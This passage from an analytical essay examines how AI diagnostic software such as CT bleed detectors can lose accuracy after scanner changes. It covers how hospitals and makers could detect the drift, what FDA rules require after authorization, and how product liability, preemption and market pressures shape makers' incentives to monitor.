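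That range is large enough to matter to patients, but it is not clear evidence of decay. Performance held up on average over the whole period, and some of the variation must be chance because each quarter included only some of the patients. COVID-19 was also an unusually fast-moving disease, so the performance of a model for brain bleeds might drift much more slowly.

Larger performance gaps have turned up between places than over time. Epic, an electronic health records vendor, supplied hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that when outside researchers tested the model on other patients, its AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised figure. This isn't strictly drift, since the model may have been that weak at the new hospital from the first day. But a hospital that never tests a model on its own patients will miss both initial weakness and later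 drift, and without an initial measurement it can't tell them apart.

### Checking inputs, outputs and diagnoses

The simplest check uses only the software's inputs. The hospital or the maker records features such as brightness, noise, slice thickness and scanner model for scans from a period when the software worked well. It then records the same features for each new week of scans and raises an alarm if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The check doesn't require knowing which patients had a bleed, so it can run on the day a new scanner arrives. It would probably have been enough in the running example, since a CT scan's file normally names the scanner that produced it.

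But this kind of alarm shows only that the images changed, and many changes do no harm. If it goes off every time a technician adjusts a protocol, people will learn to ignore it. The check also covers only the features that somebody thought to record. And it can't detect a change in what the images mean, because a lung scan from April 2020 could match one from 2019 on every feature and still indicate a different disease.

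A second check counts how often the software flags a scan. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, combined this check with input checks for chest X-ray software from several vendors. The researchers used a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total, for each finding, of how far the software's results are above or below the expected rate. Chance differences mostly cancel out, but a steady excess or shortfall builds up until the total crosses an upper or lower limit that the researchers set beforehand. They adjusted the expected rate only for patients' age and sex, and acknowledged that this may not capture every change in the mix of patients.

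This check is weak when the condition is rare. If ten of 1,000 scans show a bleed, a detector that catches 90 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other scans will flag about 59 scans. If it starts catching only 80 percent of bleeds, it will flag about 58, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between weeks. If the new scanner's images also produce a few extra false alarms, the total may not fall at all. Even a real drop in flags may mean only that fewer patients were bleeding.

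The remaining check measures accuracy directly, by comparing the software's flags with confirmed diagnoses. The comparison has to include scans the software did not flag, because a hospital that reviews only the flagged ones learns how many were false alarms but cannot find the bleeds the software missed.

The usual standard for checking the software is the radiologist's final report, which is convenient because it already exists. But radiologists also miss small bleeds, and they may be more likely to do so when the software hasn't flagged the scan. If both miss the same bleed, the scan is counted as a correct negative. To address this, Tombach and colleagues had another radiologist reread the scans, which is sound practice in a study but expensive to do every month.

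Some software reports X-rays that no radiologist reads. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, about proposals in the United Kingdom, points out that hospitals can then no longer audit disagreements between the software and radiologists. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. That would work, but it would take up some of the time that the software was supposed to save.

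### How long it takes to confirm a fall

Even with perfect diagnoses, a hospital needs a surprising number of scans to be confident that accuracy has dropped.

Suppose that the bleed detector's sensitivity, the share of bleeds that it flags, has fallen from 90 to 80 percent. The hospital wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time if sensitivity is still 90 percent, and that catches the fall 80 percent of the time if it has happened. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed bleeds it needs:

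n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent that the hospital chose. The square roots reflect how much the results vary by chance at each level of sensitivity. Among 69 bleeds, the hospital would expect about seven misses if nothing had changed and about 14 if sensitivity had dropped to 80 percent. (The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation asks for somewhat more bleeds.)

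If 1 percent of head CTs show a bleed, the hospital will find 69 bleeds in roughly 6,900 scans with confirmed diagnoses. At 20 head CTs a day, that takes more than 11 months. If the hospital trusts its radiologists' reports, it can search them for bleeds and check whether the software flagged each one, which avoids rereading all 6,900 scans but doesn't shorten the wait.

The wait depends heavily on how common bleeds are. At the rate Tombach and colleagues found, about 660 scans would be enough, or roughly a month's work at the same pace. The wait also depends on the size of the drop. A drop from 90 to 85 percent takes about 253 bleeds to detect. If 1 percent of scans show a bleed, that means about 25,300 scans over about three and a half years, by which time the hospital may have replaced the scanner again.

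The maker could gather the evidence much faster. If 50 hospitals of this size use its software, together they see 69 bleeds in about a week. But pooling all the results would not help if only one hospital had changed its scanner, because overall sensitivity would fall only from 90 to 89.8 percent, and a test on 69 bleeds has almost no chance of detecting that. The maker would have to sort the results by scanner model. Then, if several hospitals had bought the same new scanner, it could find the problem well before any one of them could.

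The maker is therefore often better placed to look for drift, at least when the fault follows a type of equipment. If a change is peculiar to one hospital, such as a new policy on whom to scan, that hospital will usually learn about it first. The maker also can't do the comparison alone, because the hospitals hold the final diagnoses and would have to agree to share them.

### What federal law requires after authorization

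A maker still has federal duties after FDA authorizes its device. Some are general controls that apply to nearly every device, and FDA can impose others on particular products. The table lists the main ones.

| Federal rule | When the duty begins | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports (21 C.F.R. Part 803) | The maker learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way likely to cause one if it happened again | Investigate the event and report it to FDA, usually within 30 days |
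| Reports of corrections and removals (Part 806) | The maker corrects or withdraws devices to reduce a risk to health | Tell FDA within 10 working days |
| Quality system (Part 820) | The duty is continuous | Gather feedback after sale, analyze it and correct the problems it reveals |
| Surveillance orders (section 522 of the device law) | FDA orders surveillance of a Class II or III device that meets one of the statutory tests | Submit a plan within 30 days and carry it out, generally for up to three years |
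| Conditions on premarket approval | FDA writes them into its approval order | Whatever the order says, which can include continuing evaluation of the device |

The reporting rules do little about a decline that nobody has noticed, because Part 803 applies once the maker has learned of an event and Part 806 applies once it has decided to act.

The quality-system rule comes closest to a general duty to look for drift. On February 2, 2026, FDA replaced most of the rule's text with an international standard, ISO 13485. The standard requires a maker to have a documented procedure for gathering information after production, to analyze that information, and to use it in managing risk. If a company's risk analysis lists scanner changes as a danger, an FDA inspector could reasonably ask how the company expects to find out when a scanner change has reduced accuracy.

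The standard leaves much to the company's discretion, however. It does not explicitly require makers of diagnostic software to compare the software's results with confirmed diagnoses, or specify how often they should. A maker that logs every complaint, analyzes the log each quarter and finds nothing about missed bleeds can plausibly argue that it has complied.

FDA could require a maker to monitor a particular product for drift by issuing an order under section 522. One statutory test is whether the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, and a bleed detector probably meets it. The order could require accuracy checks broken down by scanner model. But a maker has no duty to monitor under this section unless it receives an order. Similarly, conditions on premarket approval bind a maker only if FDA imposes them, and they can apply only to the few AI devices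 that have premarket approval.

So these rules generally don't require a maker to measure how accurate its device is in use, unless FDA has written that duty into an approval order or a special control.

Cybersecurity law offers a model for a general monitoring duty. In 2022, Congress required the maker of any "cyber device" to give FDA a plan to "monitor, identify, and address" security weaknesses after sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the term covers software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, so it would include most products like the bleed detector. Makers of these products have no similar duty to plan for changes in performance, such as those a new scanner can cause.

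When Congress funded FDA for fiscal 2026, it gave the agency 90 days to report whether it needs new legal authority to oversee the performance and patient safety of AI devices after hospitals start using them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended in 2024 that FDA identify the legal changes it would need to oversee AI devices properly. The Congressional Research Service reports that others think FDA's present powers are sufficient. There is some support for that view, since section 522 and special controls already let FDA require accuracy checks for one product or one type of product, but using those powers across more than 1,500 entries on FDA's list would be slow.

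If federal law doesn't require a maker to check its device's accuracy, a patient with an approved device usually has no parallel claim over missing checks. Negligence law is then the main legal reason for the maker of a cleared device to do them.

### FDA's draft guidance and its request for comment

According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), FDA acknowledged in January 2025 draft guidance that the performance of AI devices can change in use. FDA said that makers may include a monitoring plan in their application to support the agency's evaluation of how they control risk, but the plan is optional. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, which closely paraphrases the draft, says FDA asks companies that "elect to employ" monitoring to describe their plan.

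Under the draft, FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless a special control for that device type calls for one. FDA may require a plan as a special control for a De Novo device or as a condition of premarket approval, MedTech Dive reported. Monitoring would therefore remain voluntary for nearly all AI devices.

More of the draft is about testing before sale. FDA recommends that makers test, where the risk justifies it, how well a model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". A hospital's purchase of a new scanner is among the most foreseeable of these changes. FDA also suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for validating a device, and that makers report results separately for different equipment. A maker that followed this advice might have caught the bleed detector's weakness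 before selling it if one of the sites had the right kind of scanner, though testing before sale cannot cover scanners that do not exist yet.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if it had the resources. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who runs FDA's device center, told a conference that the center planned to finish it, according to MedTech Dive. On October 1, FDA made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Priority status does not guarantee publication, since one of the documents on the new lists was left over from the year before. Even the final version would be guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking a rule.

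In September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It said that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

Judging by its questions, FDA seems to have had no settled method in mind. It asked which measures people use and over what period, what should trigger a closer look, how to divide the work between human experts and automated checks, and what had encouraged or prevented monitoring. It was particularly interested in methods already in use "at scale". FDA had said at the start that it was not proposing a policy change. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025, and FDA asked about monitoring again in its request for views on generative AI, FDA (2026).

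### What makers and hospitals do in practice

Nobody seems to have counted how many authorized AI devices have a published study of their accuracy after sale. The nearest figure is from Lunde, who linked 2.5 percent of them to a registered prospective trial. That probably understates the published evidence on accuracy, because a hospital that uses a device can study it without registering a trial. The figure also leaves out any monitoring that companies do but don't publish.

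Bleed detectors are among the better-studied products, and the results are a reason to check them locally. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that sensitivity ranged from 68 to 100 percent across studies. The studies covered different products and patients, so the range doesn't show whether any single product got worse. But performance was lower in prospective studies, which follow new patients, than in studies of stored scans. In one study, the software failed to process 5.5 percent of the scans that showed a bleed. A radiologist who sees no flag on such a scan could easily assume that the software had analyzed it and found no bleed.

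Even a good study of this kind measures accuracy once. Someone has to measure it again at the same hospital to show drift, and journals have little reason to publish a second paper reporting that nothing changed.

Most hospitals do some checking of their AI models, but a large minority do none. Among 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models, 61 percent tested accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent tested for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a 2024 national sample in which 58.1 percent of hospitals did some monitoring after installing a model. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift.

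Both figures cover predictive models, such as those that use health records to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and FDA does not regulate all of these as devices. A hospital that tests its sepsis model may never have tested its CT software, or the reverse. The figures are also self-reported, and they depend on how many models a hospital must evaluate to be counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which also draws on a national survey, counts a hospital as evaluating its models only if it did so for most or all of them. Under such a rule, a hospital that carefully checks its two riskiest models but ignores ten others would be counted as not evaluating its models.

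*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that rural hospitals and those serving the poorest areas are significantly less likely to check their AI. Thomason and colleagues add that small and rural hospitals may lack the expertise, data and infrastructure to audit it. Even with that expertise, a hospital that does five head CTs a day, with bleeds in 1 percent of them, would need almost four years to collect 69 bleeds, so it could not confirm a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent in a reasonable time.

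Monitoring records can also be lost. In the FAMOS study, the system kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers collected one site's data after that, so they could not reanalyze that site's input and output checks and reported those results only for the other site. If researchers studying monitoring can lose these records, a busy radiology department can too. A patient who sues two years later may find that nobody kept a record of what the software did with other patients' scans.

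*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals make somebody responsible for each model and decide in advance when to switch it off. This advice is easy to follow and probably good. In the running example, a rule that nobody replaces a CT scanner without telling the person responsible for the bleed detector might have prevented the injury without any statistical analysis.

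### Why a missed diagnosis seldom leads to a report

If neither the maker nor the hospital measures accuracy, the remaining safeguard is reports of bad outcomes. Such reports are rare for AI devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched FDA's adverse event database for 903 AI devices and found reports on 52, fewer than 6 percent, up to August 2024.

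A shortage of reports is poor evidence that a device is working, since it might only mean that few hospitals use the device. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 29 of those 43 had no report in the database. The researchers searched by device and company name, so they may have missed reports filed under a different name. Even so, makers often seem to learn about faults in some other way, perhaps from their own tests or from complaints that they did not have to report.

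A missed flag is especially unlikely to produce a report. In the worked example, a hospital with 6,900 head CTs and 69 bleeds a year would see about seven missed flags at the old sensitivity and 14 at the new one. The extra misses would come about once every seven weeks or so, spread among whichever radiologists are on duty, and none of them would have reason to think the others had seen the same thing. In most of these cases the radiologist will reach the scan in the ordinary queue, find the bleed and call the surgeon, and the patient may be no worse off.

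False alarms are easier to notice than misses because they interrupt people. A radiologist who stops other work to read a flagged scan and finds it normal will remember it, and may complain if it keeps happening. A scan without a flag looks the same whether the software was right, was wrong or never processed it. Makers therefore probably hear much more about false alarms than about misses, and a company that adjusts its software in response to complaints could make misses more common.

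When a patient is harmed, the hospital will ask why the scan waited. A busy night with one radiologist on duty is a believable answer, and an investigator who accepts it may never look at the software. Thomason and colleagues call the more general difficulty the "black box" problem, in which the model's opaque workings obscure any part it played in an injury.

Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Even if someone at the hospital suspects the software, the maker could plausibly argue that a single miss is not a malfunction if the label specifies a sensitivity of only 90 percent. A sensitivity of 80 percent would not meet the specification, but nobody could detect that from a single case.

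Part 803 also requires hospitals to report a death or serious injury within 10 working days of learning of information that reasonably suggests a device may have contributed to it. They must report deaths to both FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the misses that radiologists caught in time can all go unreported. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* concludes that waiting for adverse event reports is likely to be insufficient, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

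The patient in the running example was left with a permanent disability, which is a serious injury. If the hospital had told the maker that a missing flag might have contributed to the injury, the maker would have had to investigate. That investigation might have been the first time since the scanner changed that anyone compared the software's flags with the radiologists' final readings.

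## Whether liability changes what device makers do

A maker could compare its software's flags with the radiologists' final readings every month, without waiting for an injury. Whether it does depends partly on what the comparison costs and how much of the harm it expects to pay for if it never checks.

### When monitoring pays for the maker

Let c be the yearly cost of monitoring and H the harm that monitoring prevents, in dollars. Let q be the share of that harm the maker expects to pay for through verdicts and settlements. If liability were its only concern, the maker would monitor when

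c < q × H

Monitoring is worthwhile for society as a whole whenever c is less than H. If q is below 1, the maker will therefore skip some checks that are worth their cost.

Suppose monitoring the bleed detector costs $0.6 million a year and prevents three injuries that would each cause $1 million of harm. Spending $0.6 million to avoid $3 million of harm is worthwhile, but the maker does it only if q is above 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2.

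q could easily fall short of that. If one injured patient in four sues and half of those who sue recover their full losses, q is 0.125. The obstacles in state law lower q, and most patients never learn that software had any part in their care, which lowers it further.

Preemption lowers q further, but it changes the maker's behavior only if q would be above 0.2 without it. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate this.

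| Situation | q without preemption | q with preemption | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients rarely trace an injury to the software | 0.05 | 0.01 | None, because the maker would not have monitored anyway |
| Patients often sue and often win | 0.40 | 0.02 | The maker stops monitoring |
| Preemption bars only some of the claims | 0.50 | 0.30 | None, because the maker still monitors |

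Preemption usually doesn't change the share of harm that the maker of a cleared device expects to pay for. So if the maker of a cleared AI device expects to pay for very little of the harm the device causes, the reason is probably something other than preemption.

The dividing line also depends on the maker's size, so liability too weak to lead a start-up to monitor its device could still be enough for a large company. Much of the cost of monitoring is fixed, because the company builds the system once, however many hospitals use it. If a competitor sells to ten times as many hospitals, its monitoring might cost $1.5 million and prevent 30 injuries, and it would monitor at any q above 0.05.

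A start-up also can't pay more than it has. If it has $5 million in assets and no insurance, and patients win $50 million, they collect a tenth of the award, so its q can't rise above 0.1 however favorable the law is to patients.

Software complicates this because the maker can repair it after sale. The economists Chen and Hua (2012) modeled a company that can spend money on safety before sale, fix problems afterwards, or do both. Because the two trade off in their model, more liability first reduced spending before sale and then, at higher levels, increased it. A software company that expects to patch its product might rationally test it less, but this is reasonable only if the company finds out what needs patching.

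### How liability can discourage looking

Monitoring may affect how much the maker pays for the injuries that still happen, though the simple model assumes it doesn't. A maker that finds a problem has to consider whether to report it to FDA, and a patient's lawyer can ask for the maker's analysis and show it to a jury.

Suppose that five injuries a year would occur without monitoring, each causing $1 million in harm, and that monitoring would prevent three of them. If the maker expects to pay 30 percent of the harm, it would pay $1.5 million a year without monitoring. With monitoring, it would pay $0.6 million for the monitoring and $0.6 million for the two remaining injuries, a total of $1.2 million, so it chooses to monitor.

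Now suppose the company's own records make the two remaining cases much easier to win, and the share it pays for them doubles to 60 percent. Looking would then cost $1.8 million, so the maker is better off not knowing, even though q started well above the 0.2 threshold.

The result changes again if juries treat the failure to monitor as carelessness. If that raises the share the maker pays without monitoring from 30 to 50 percent, not monitoring costs it $2.5 million, and the maker monitors despite the damaging records.

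Liability encourages monitoring when patients can win without the maker's data, when courts expect a careful company to check, and when the maker can act quickly on what it finds. Warning hospitals promptly strengthens this incentive considerably, because it leaves fewer injuries that the maker's records could be used to prove. Liability discourages monitoring when almost no one could trace an injury to the device without the maker's data, or when the law penalizes only companies that knew of the harm. Makers of approved devices often face the latter situation, because their main liability is for hiding harm they have already discovered.

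Evidence law gives some protection to a device maker that repairs its product after an injury. In federal court, the patient generally can't use the repair to prove that the original product was defective, but many courts will still admit the internal analysis that led to it.

Some evidence suggests that device companies worry about liability. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They looked at mass litigation, in which a single federal judge handles the early stages of many similar suits, and identified 215,483 cases against 16 of the companies. During the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants became about 40 percent less likely to submit a new product to FDA in the affected category.

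Submissions stayed down for as long as the litigation lasted, whether short or long, and recovered around the second year after it ended. That pattern suggests that companies were waiting for the cases to finish, although the time it takes to design a safer product could account for part of the drop. Lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during litigation because a new design can look like an admission about the old one, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they had this concern.

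This evidence is about product launches, which are much more public than accuracy checks. Still, a company that delays a safer implant because it fears how the launch will look in court might also hesitate to commission a study of its own software.

Galasso and Luo also found that a product with more public adverse event reports was more likely to face mass litigation, while additional hidden reports made no difference. The hidden reports came through an FDA program that, from 1999 to 2019, let makers of certain devices send some reports as quarterly summaries, which the agency kept out of its public database. Makers submitted about 5.8 million reports this way before journalists revealed the program and FDA ended it.

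A maker that finds and reports drift is therefore probably giving plaintiffs' lawyers a lead. That gives makers a reason to avoid learning about drift, though not necessarily to hide drift they know about. The hidden reports didn't increase with the number of deaths and injuries, and industry insiders said companies used the program mainly to save work.

### Liability and regulation in theory

If fear of lawsuits can lead companies to avoid looking for problems, one might prefer that FDA require them to monitor. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the usual starting point for economists, compares liability and regulation on four points.

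Liability works better than regulation where companies know more about the risk than the regulator does, because it leaves them to choose the precautions. It also saves administrative costs, since courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better where companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause or would probably not be sued for it.

All four of Shavell's factors apply strongly to AI diagnostic software. Two favor liability, because the maker knows its model and training data far better than FDA does, and FDA would have trouble writing a monitoring rule for each of more than a thousand products. The other two favor regulation, because many makers are small and might be unable to pay full damages, and a patient whose bleed the software missed will rarely suspect the software. On Shavell's reasoning, neither liability nor regulation is enough alone.

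Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) gave another reason for using both regulation and liability. Under negligence law, a company often can't tell in advance how much care a court will demand. Depending on the uncertainty, it may take too little care or too much. A regulatory minimum can correct the shortfall, and it can be lower than it would have to be without liability, because the threat of suits also encourages care. This argument fits AI monitoring well, since no court seems to have decided how often a careful company should check for drift.

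Under either theory, preemption is hard to defend where FDA has required nothing, because *Riegel* can then remove the pressure of liability on a matter that regulation doesn't cover. Simon, Shachar and Cohen's argument for liability as a backup responds to the same gap.

Sharkey adds that lawsuits produce information. When a technology's risks are poorly understood, as they were in the early years of hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas, lawsuits by people who were harmed reveal risks that regulators can then write rules about. On this view, liability is most useful before anyone knows what the rules should be. FDA's questions about how to measure AI performance suggest that medical AI is at that stage. But somebody has to notice the harm before a lawsuit can reveal anything. A slow fall in an AI device's sensitivity is harder to see than a polluted well, and the patients it harms may never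 find out what happened.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists Polinsky and Shavell argued that for widely sold products, the benefits of product liability may well be smaller than its costs. They reasoned that customers avoid dangerous products, regulators set standards, and insurance already pays many victims' bills. They also thought it reasonable to assume that each dollar paid to a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. They found little evidence in studies of cars, small aircraft and vaccines that liability had made those products safer.

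John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that weak evidence of a benefit isn't evidence that there is none, and that markets and regulators miss many hazards. They also objected to judging the law only by its effect on safety. In their view, a person whom a company has wrongfully injured is entitled to hold it to account, whether or not the lawsuit prevents future injuries.

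For AI diagnostics, much of this dispute depends on who can observe the failures. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is strongest for products whose accidents become widely known, and weak where a hospital can't tell a good detector from one whose performance has drifted. Injured patients have the same difficulty, so although poor information is a reason to distrust the market here, it is not much of a reason to trust lawsuits instead.

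### Lawsuits and safety after *Riegel*

In 2008, *Riegel* gave makers of approved devices a liability protection that makers of cleared devices didn't get. Comparing the two groups can therefore partly test whether liability affects behavior. If it does, their behavior should have diverged after the ruling.

PMA and 510(k) devices did differ in how often patients sued. Galasso and Luo compared PMA devices with the 510(k) devices that had the most adverse event reports, since most cleared devices rarely face mass litigation. After 2008, the yearly chance that a company was facing mass litigation over a type of device fell by about three percentage points for PMA devices relative to the others, even though plaintiffs' lawyers looked for ways around the decision. One was to plead a manufacturing defect, for which Galasso and Luo cite the legal scholars Gentry and McMichael (2020).

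The decision also seems to have weakened the link between mass litigation and new products. Before 2008, mass litigation over a PMA device was associated with a drop in new products of that type, but afterwards there was no clear drop. Galasso and Luo suggest that the suits that survived were less often about design, and so gave companies less reason to hold back a new device. However, the later estimate is imprecise and consistent with either a moderate decrease or a moderate increase.

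In the model, this shows that *Riegel* reduced q. It doesn't show that makers of approved devices took less care as a result, because the study didn't test how the decision affected recalls, injuries or reporting.

Such a test would be difficult because recalls and reports depend partly on how carefully makers look for problems. If makers of approved devices looked less carefully after 2008, their products might have become more dangerous while recalls and reports fell. A researcher who found no increase in reports therefore couldn't tell whether preemption had done no harm or had done the harm its critics feared. Researchers would need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on the maker, such as patients' later medical records.

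The study has better evidence that being sued makes companies design safer products. The share of adverse event reports involving a death or injury was about 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation than for earlier devices, and 47 points lower for devices introduced after the litigation ended. The total number of reports also fell. During litigation, companies put slightly more of their patenting into safety, measured by words such as "reliable" or "failure" in a patent's title or summary.

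These differences are large, but they don't account for how many patients received each device. Surgeons who had read about the lawsuits may have used the new products less, or avoided using them in their sickest patients. The results also depend on just 28 litigated device types out of 2,089. The patent evidence doesn't depend on how much the devices were used, and it shows a much smaller change that disappeared when the litigation ended.

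A bigger obstacle to applying these findings to AI is that the studies show companies responding to thousands of lawsuits, and the makers of AI diagnostics have faced hardly any. In 2018, patients filed 34,448 federal product suits against device companies, and 97 percent of them were in mass litigations. These usually involve a product that injures many people in a similar and visible way, such as a metal hip that fails. Patients harmed by a bleed detector whose accuracy has drifted would be scattered among hospitals, with different injuries and different reasons for the delay in their care, and few would know about one another.

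### When FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, looked at what happened when companies lost a legal defense. In the 1990s FDA moved many types of device, including ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, which generally freed their makers from FDA review before sale.

Serious adverse events fell significantly for the reclassified devices compared with similar devices whose class hadn't changed, and companies filed more safety-related patents. A subset of the data that included insurance claims gave the same result after adjusting for how often doctors used the devices.

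Rogers attributes part of this improvement to liability. At the time, many courts let the maker of a Class II device cite compliance with FDA's rules as a defense. Class I makers had no such defense, so when a device moved from Class II to Class I, its maker became more exposed to lawsuits. Two results support this explanation. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which have assets to lose, while a small company can escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. And when FDA moved another group of devices down after the defense was no longer available, safety showed no detectable change.

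This is probably the best available evidence that liability can partly substitute for regulation. It is indirect, because Rogers infers the role of liability from which companies improved and when, without measuring lawsuits against each of them. The devices were also mature products whose failures were well understood. Rogers thinks lighter review can increase risk when people are still discovering how a technology fails, a condition that fits AI diagnostics better than tubing.

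The later group of devices may be the closest precedent for AI. If FDA exempted some AI radiology software from 510(k) review, as it has considered doing, the makers would lose almost no legal protection, because *Lohr* already leaves them with very little. They would face no new exposure to lawsuits to make up for the lost review. Anyone who cites this research to support exempting AI devices should explain what would replace the extra liability.

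Moves from Class III to Class II, such as the one for soft contact lenses in 1994, had no significant effect on serious adverse events. Rogers assumes that makers kept their compliance defense after these moves. Today, makers of a reclassified device would lose most of the protection that *Riegel* gives them, which makes FDA's 2020 reclassification of computer-aided detection software a possible natural experiment. The effect of liability would be hard to measure, though, because FDA also made its review less demanding when liability increased, and only a few products had been approved beforehand.

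### The CT overdoses

Makers sometimes improve safety even when liability rules haven't changed. In October 2009, FDA warned that Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had reconfigured a CT scanner to show doctors blood flow more clearly, and the error dated back about a year. The case closely resembles that of the bleed detector.

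FDA eventually learned of about 385 patients at six hospitals who were overexposed to radiation from GE and Toshiba scanners. It concluded that neither company had broken FDA rules, because the scanners would not have caused an overdose if hospitals had used them as the makers specified.

The companies responded anyway. Patenting on ways to control or reduce radiation rose by about 110 percent relative to other patenting on the same kinds of machine, according to *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). Companies also submitted more new radiation-based imaging products to FDA, and the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned dose. Some improvements were simple, such as a warning when a scan was about to exceed a set level, while others required a different method of building the image. The industry association soon made dose checks part of its standards. Companies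 not involved in the accidents made similar changes.

Makers improved the safety of CT scanners mainly because customers wanted safer machines and were willing to pay for them. After 2010, high-radiation scans of Medicare patients fell by about 20 percent relative to comparable scans, while hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their scanners. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to this demand, since a hospital that gives a patient too much radiation can also be sued, so the episode doesn't separate the effect of reputation from that of liability. But it does show that a maker can have strong reasons to fix a problem for which it is unlikely to be held responsible.

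A warning about an excessive dose is much like the alarm for unfamiliar images that the bleed detector lacked. If a newspaper reported that 200 patients had waited too long for treatment because a scanner change had stopped their hospital's software from detecting bleeds, makers would probably add such alarms quickly to both cleared and approved products.

Reputational pressure begins only once a failure becomes public. Cedars-Sinai could count the victims because it could look up the dose each patient had received, but cases that AI software failed to flag are much harder to count. Reputational pressure is therefore likely to work well against dramatic failures of AI software and badly against gradual drift in its performance.

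### When liability drives suppliers away

More liability is not always better. In the 1980s, DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, which made artificial jaw joints. The joints failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which still had money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits, and large chemical companies began refusing to sell materials to implant makers of any kind.

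Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on implants other than jaw and breast implants, such as heart valves and artificial hips. Patents on these implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other medical devices. DuPont's own patenting didn't fall, because implants had been a tiny part of its business. By a rough calculation, the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided. Congress protected material suppliers from most such suits in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

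The damage came from placing liability on companies that had little to gain from the market and little control over the design. Galasso and Luo think the same problem could easily arise in AI, because many of its innovators are start-ups that might go bankrupt and leave patients looking for someone richer to sue. A large technology company that rents computing power or a general-purpose model to medical start-ups might well decide that the business isn't worth the risk. That is a reason to be careful about who is liable, but a much weaker argument against liability for the company that designed and sold the bleed detector.

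The evidence across industries doesn't show that liability generally stifles innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that when states made it harder to sue doctors, patenting of medical devices fell, apparently because doctors who worried less about lawsuits wanted fewer new safety devices. Neither study measured how makers monitor their products after sale. Galasso and Luo's result suggests that makers respond to their customers' liability as well as their own, which is relevant to AI because hospitals are often easier to sue than software companies.

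### Hospital buyers, insurers, FDA and shareholders

Besides reducing damages, monitoring benefits a maker if accurate software keeps customers who would otherwise have left. With this gain added to the model as b, the maker monitors when c is less than q × H + b. In the running example, a gain of $0.3 million a year would lower the threshold for q from 0.2 to 0.1. A gain of more than $0.6 million a year would make monitoring profitable even without liability, so preemption would not affect whether the maker monitors.

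Hospital buyers could supply much of that gain. A large hospital chain could refuse to license a detector unless the maker reported its accuracy every quarter for each scanner model. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) advises device companies to let liability risk guide their research from the start, and a maker could sell monitoring to hospitals as a safety feature. But hospitals buy based on what they can see when they sign, such as price and the accuracy on the label, and they can't yet see how a detector's accuracy will drift over the next year. A company that monitors honestly may even look worse than one that doesn't, because it has bad months to disclose.

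Liability insurance can strengthen or weaken a device maker's incentive to monitor its product. It gives small companies the money to pay for harm, and an insurer could encourage monitoring by charging less to companies that do it. If the premium is the same either way, insurance weakens the incentive because the insurer pays for the injuries. Insurers set prices largely from past claims, and there have been few over AI diagnostics. An insurer that expects almost no claims has little reason to ask about drift in a device's performance. Insurance therefore tends to pass on whatever incentive liability creates and add little to it.

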